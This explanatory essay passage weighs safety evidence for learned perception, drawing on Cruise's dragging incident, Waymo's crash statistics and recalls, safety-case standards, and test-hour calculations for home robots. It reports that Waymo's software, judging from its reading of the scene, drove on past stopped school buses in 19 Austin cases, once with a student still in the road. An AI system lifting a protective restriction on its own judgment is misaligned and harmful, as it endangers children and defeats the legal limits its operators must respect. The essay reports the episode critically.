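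In a factory, by contrast, once somebody has tripped a light curtain, the machine stays stopped until a person who can see the whole hazardous area presses a reset button. A driverless taxi could likewise wait until a remote employee had checked its cameras, but that works only if the cameras show what is under the car.

Cruise told some regulators that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, but not that the car had then dragged her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and, according to Cruise, gave that omission as one of its reasons. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Outsiders judge a learned system mainly from the company's own data, so an omission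 makes the rest of that data harder to trust.

### Waymo's record

Alphabet's driverless-car company, Waymo, has the best evidence that learned perception can keep people safe. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those of all human-driven passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most.

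| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's crashes, and the number expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 182 and 1,023 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 and 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 and 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

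The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events that treats the human rate as exactly known. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, even those in which its car had stopped in the road or no other vehicle was involved. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was parked in a valid space.

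Waymo's researchers published the method in a journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles. In July 2026 the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached similar conclusions, finding 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). Its estimates for crashes of all kinds ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. Differences in which crashes are reportable to the police may explain some of that spread.

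The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it is a fairly low bar. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that partly addresses this problem by comparing Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars.

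Another objection is that Waymo adjusts the injury rate for human drivers upward, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Quartz (2026) points out that its cars have also driven in almost no snow and only on roads mapped in advance. Waymo's record doesn't apply to other companies either. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but without mileage data it can compare only the mix of crash types, not crash rates.

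The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these with injuries, 48% fewer than expected, and they make up almost half of its injury crashes. The insurers' institute found that Waymo's cars rear-end others 91% less often than human drivers do, so most of the 88 probably involved someone hitting a Waymo from behind. If needless braking caused some of those crashes, then excessive caution can injure people on the road, a risk that a slow robot arm mostly avoids.

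### School buses, floods and closed lanes

American law generally requires drivers to stay stopped behind a school bus while its red lights flash. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Austin's school district counted 19 cases, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was reportedly still in the road.

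The cause is closer to the kitchen robot's problem than anything in the Uber or Cruise crashes is. Waymo had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), the software could decide to drive on if it judged that the stopped car might be in the bus's way. Whether a trained model or a written rule made that judgment, the car used its reading of the scene to lift a restriction that was protecting children.

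Nobody reported an injury, so the episode does not appear in Waymo's injury statistics. A system can have an excellent average safety record and still have a serious fault in one kind of situation, just as a conformal guarantee can hold on average but fail when a person is on the floor.

Other faults led to further recalls in 2026:

- **Flooded roads.** On faster roads the cars could slow for standing water without stopping. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports.
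- **Closed freeway lanes.** At least 13 times, a car drove into a closed section of freeway, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). California later barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country.
- **Police directing traffic.** One car collided with something after following an officer's signals and then losing sight of the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* covers this recall and the freeway ban.

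Waymo first responded to the floods and the closed lanes by restricting where and when its cars drive, and planned to improve their perception later.

Federal agencies are also investigating a January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, in which a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car. Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, which would have removed almost 90% of its kinetic energy. The company also says an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder.

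### How a safety case works

Before new driving software has any record on the road, a company has to decide whether it may carry passengers. Waymo and others decide with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides one broad claim, such as "these taxis pose no unreasonable risk on these streets", into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. One might be that the car detects pedestrians at night early enough to stop.

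UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, describes what a safety case should cover. Developers have to address a long list of possible hazards or explain why any don't apply, have someone independent assess the safety case, and keep checking after release that its assumptions still hold. The standard doesn't require a minimum number of test miles or particular sensors.

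ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when every component works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. A performance level mostly leaves these out. The Tempe crash is a clear example, because the car recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. Engineers following the standard search for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as a pedestrian crossing mid-block. They test the known conditions and then try to show that few unknown ones remain, which is the hard part.

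Redundant sensing supports the claims about detection. If a camera and lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 at night and radar misses one in 100, all three fail together only once in 100 million encounters, provided the misses are independent. Developers have to justify that assumption in the safety case, as they do for the paired muting sensors in factories.

Uber's car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it detected the woman in plenty of time. All the sensors fed a single process that labelled objects and predicted their paths, so extra sensors could not correct that process's mistakes. A safety case would need redundancy in that process too, for example a second channel that brakes for any solid object on a collision course, whatever its label.

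The company writes its own safety case, so the quality of the case depends heavily on how hard the company looks for gaps. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. Waymo says it checks every new software version against acceptance criteria, and that its safety case provides an independent analysis of whether this process is appropriate. The software that drove past school buses had presumably passed those checks.

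### Three million hours without a failure

A manufacturer could instead try to prove a failure rate directly. By the calculation in the first section, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for a single robot running day and night. Failures during the test make it longer:

| Dangerous failures seen | Hours needed | Robot-years | Time for 1,000 robots at eight hours a day |
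|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 342 | 1.0 years |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 542 | 1.6 years |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 885 | 2.7 years |

Only a large fleet, such as Waymo's, can gather evidence on this scale. If its cars average 20 mph, 271.3 million miles take 13.6 million hours. Three crashes with serious injuries in that time give a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and with 95% confidence the true rate is below 6 × 10⁻⁷. Human drivers covering the same distance at the same speed would have a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

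Waymo's rate of serious crashes falls within the range for PL d, but it measures something different from PFH_D. PFH_D includes failures of a protective function that hurt nobody, while Waymo's rate includes only serious harm, even when other drivers caused it. Waymo's rate for crashes with any injury is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 13 times the PL d ceiling.

A robot's operating hours count as failure-free only if somebody would have noticed a failure. When a model classifies an occupied kitchen as empty and nobody gets hurt, the error goes unnoticed unless another sensor recorded the person. The mix of busy and quiet hours also has to match real use.

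### What an update does to the evidence

The three million hours apply to one version of the software. A manufacturer with 10,000 home robots, each running eight hours a day, needs 37 days to accumulate them. If it updates the model every month, no version completes the test.

Even Waymo has this problem. The school-bus fault affected its software from the release of 20 August 2025 until that of 5 November, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. These dates suggest that an update introduced the fault into a fleet that had already driven well over 100 million miles.

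Waymo's total rose from 127 million miles at the end of September 2025 to 170.7 million at the end of December, or about 3.4 million a week. At that pace, the fleet drove at most about 37 million miles on the affected software. At 20 mph, that is 1.8 million hours, too few to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour even with no failures. It is enough to show that injuries had not become much more common, since human drivers would have about 140 injury crashes over that distance.

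Waymo also needed evidence that its fix worked. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that updates completed by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Yet most of the violations came after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the fix had worked. The NTSB is separately investigating incidents in Austin from January 2026. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

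Waymo's crash statistics combine all versions of its driving system, because each version alone would have too little data. This is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it gives less information about the version now on the road.

A manufacturer doesn't have to start from nothing after each update. Engineers can run the old and new models on the same recordings and compare their outputs. Every dangerous error by the new model is either one the old model would also have made or one on which the two differ, so

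λ_new ≤ λ_old + δ,

where λ_old and λ_new are the two models' rates of dangerous errors per hour, and δ is the rate at which the new model makes a dangerous error that the old one didn't. Computers can process the recordings quickly, and people need to review only the disagreements. If each term is to stay below half of 10⁻⁶, each needs about six million failure-free hours, but the same recordings can serve for every later update. Thumm and colleagues' bound on PFH_D from recorded human movement also lends itself to such repeated checks. Recordings have the weakness discussed in the section on conformal prediction: they can't show how people would react to a robot that behaves differently.

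### How a home robot differs from a car

| | Driverless taxi | Home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Slow mode | Useless for passengers, and a hazard in traffic | Good enough for many chores |
| Alternative to trusting the model | Human drivers, who injure people at a known rate | The same robot at low speed, or a person doing the chore |
| Operating area | Streets that the company has mapped | Homes that the manufacturer has never seen |
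| Tasks | Driving | Carrying, cleaning, cooking, cutting and many others |
| Evidence | Millions of miles a week, with mandatory crash reports | No comparable public record |

The alternative to trusting learned perception matters most. If a city refuses to trust a taxi's perception, people drive themselves, which on Waymo's figures means one extra injury crash for about every 320,000 miles. The gain g from trusting the model, in the first section's break-even rule, therefore includes a great deal of avoided harm. If a household refuses to trust its robot's person detector, the robot usually takes longer. "Safer than a human" is a fair test for a taxi, but a robot with a knife could injure people less often than human cooks do and still be far more dangerous than the same robot with its safety limits on.

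A slow mode also makes it easier to collect evidence about a detector. A home robot could run its person detector for years while staying at 250 mm/s, recording when it would have sped up and whether another sensor then detected somebody. The detector's mistakes would hurt nobody during that time. Uber had to test its software at 45 mph, and the safeguard was a single employee, who was distracted.

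Every mile a taxi drives adds to the evidence about driving, but a household robot divides its time among many different tasks. A million hours of carrying laundry provide little evidence about holding a bread knife. If each robot slices bread for five minutes a day, 100,000 robots would need about a year to accumulate three million hours of slicing.
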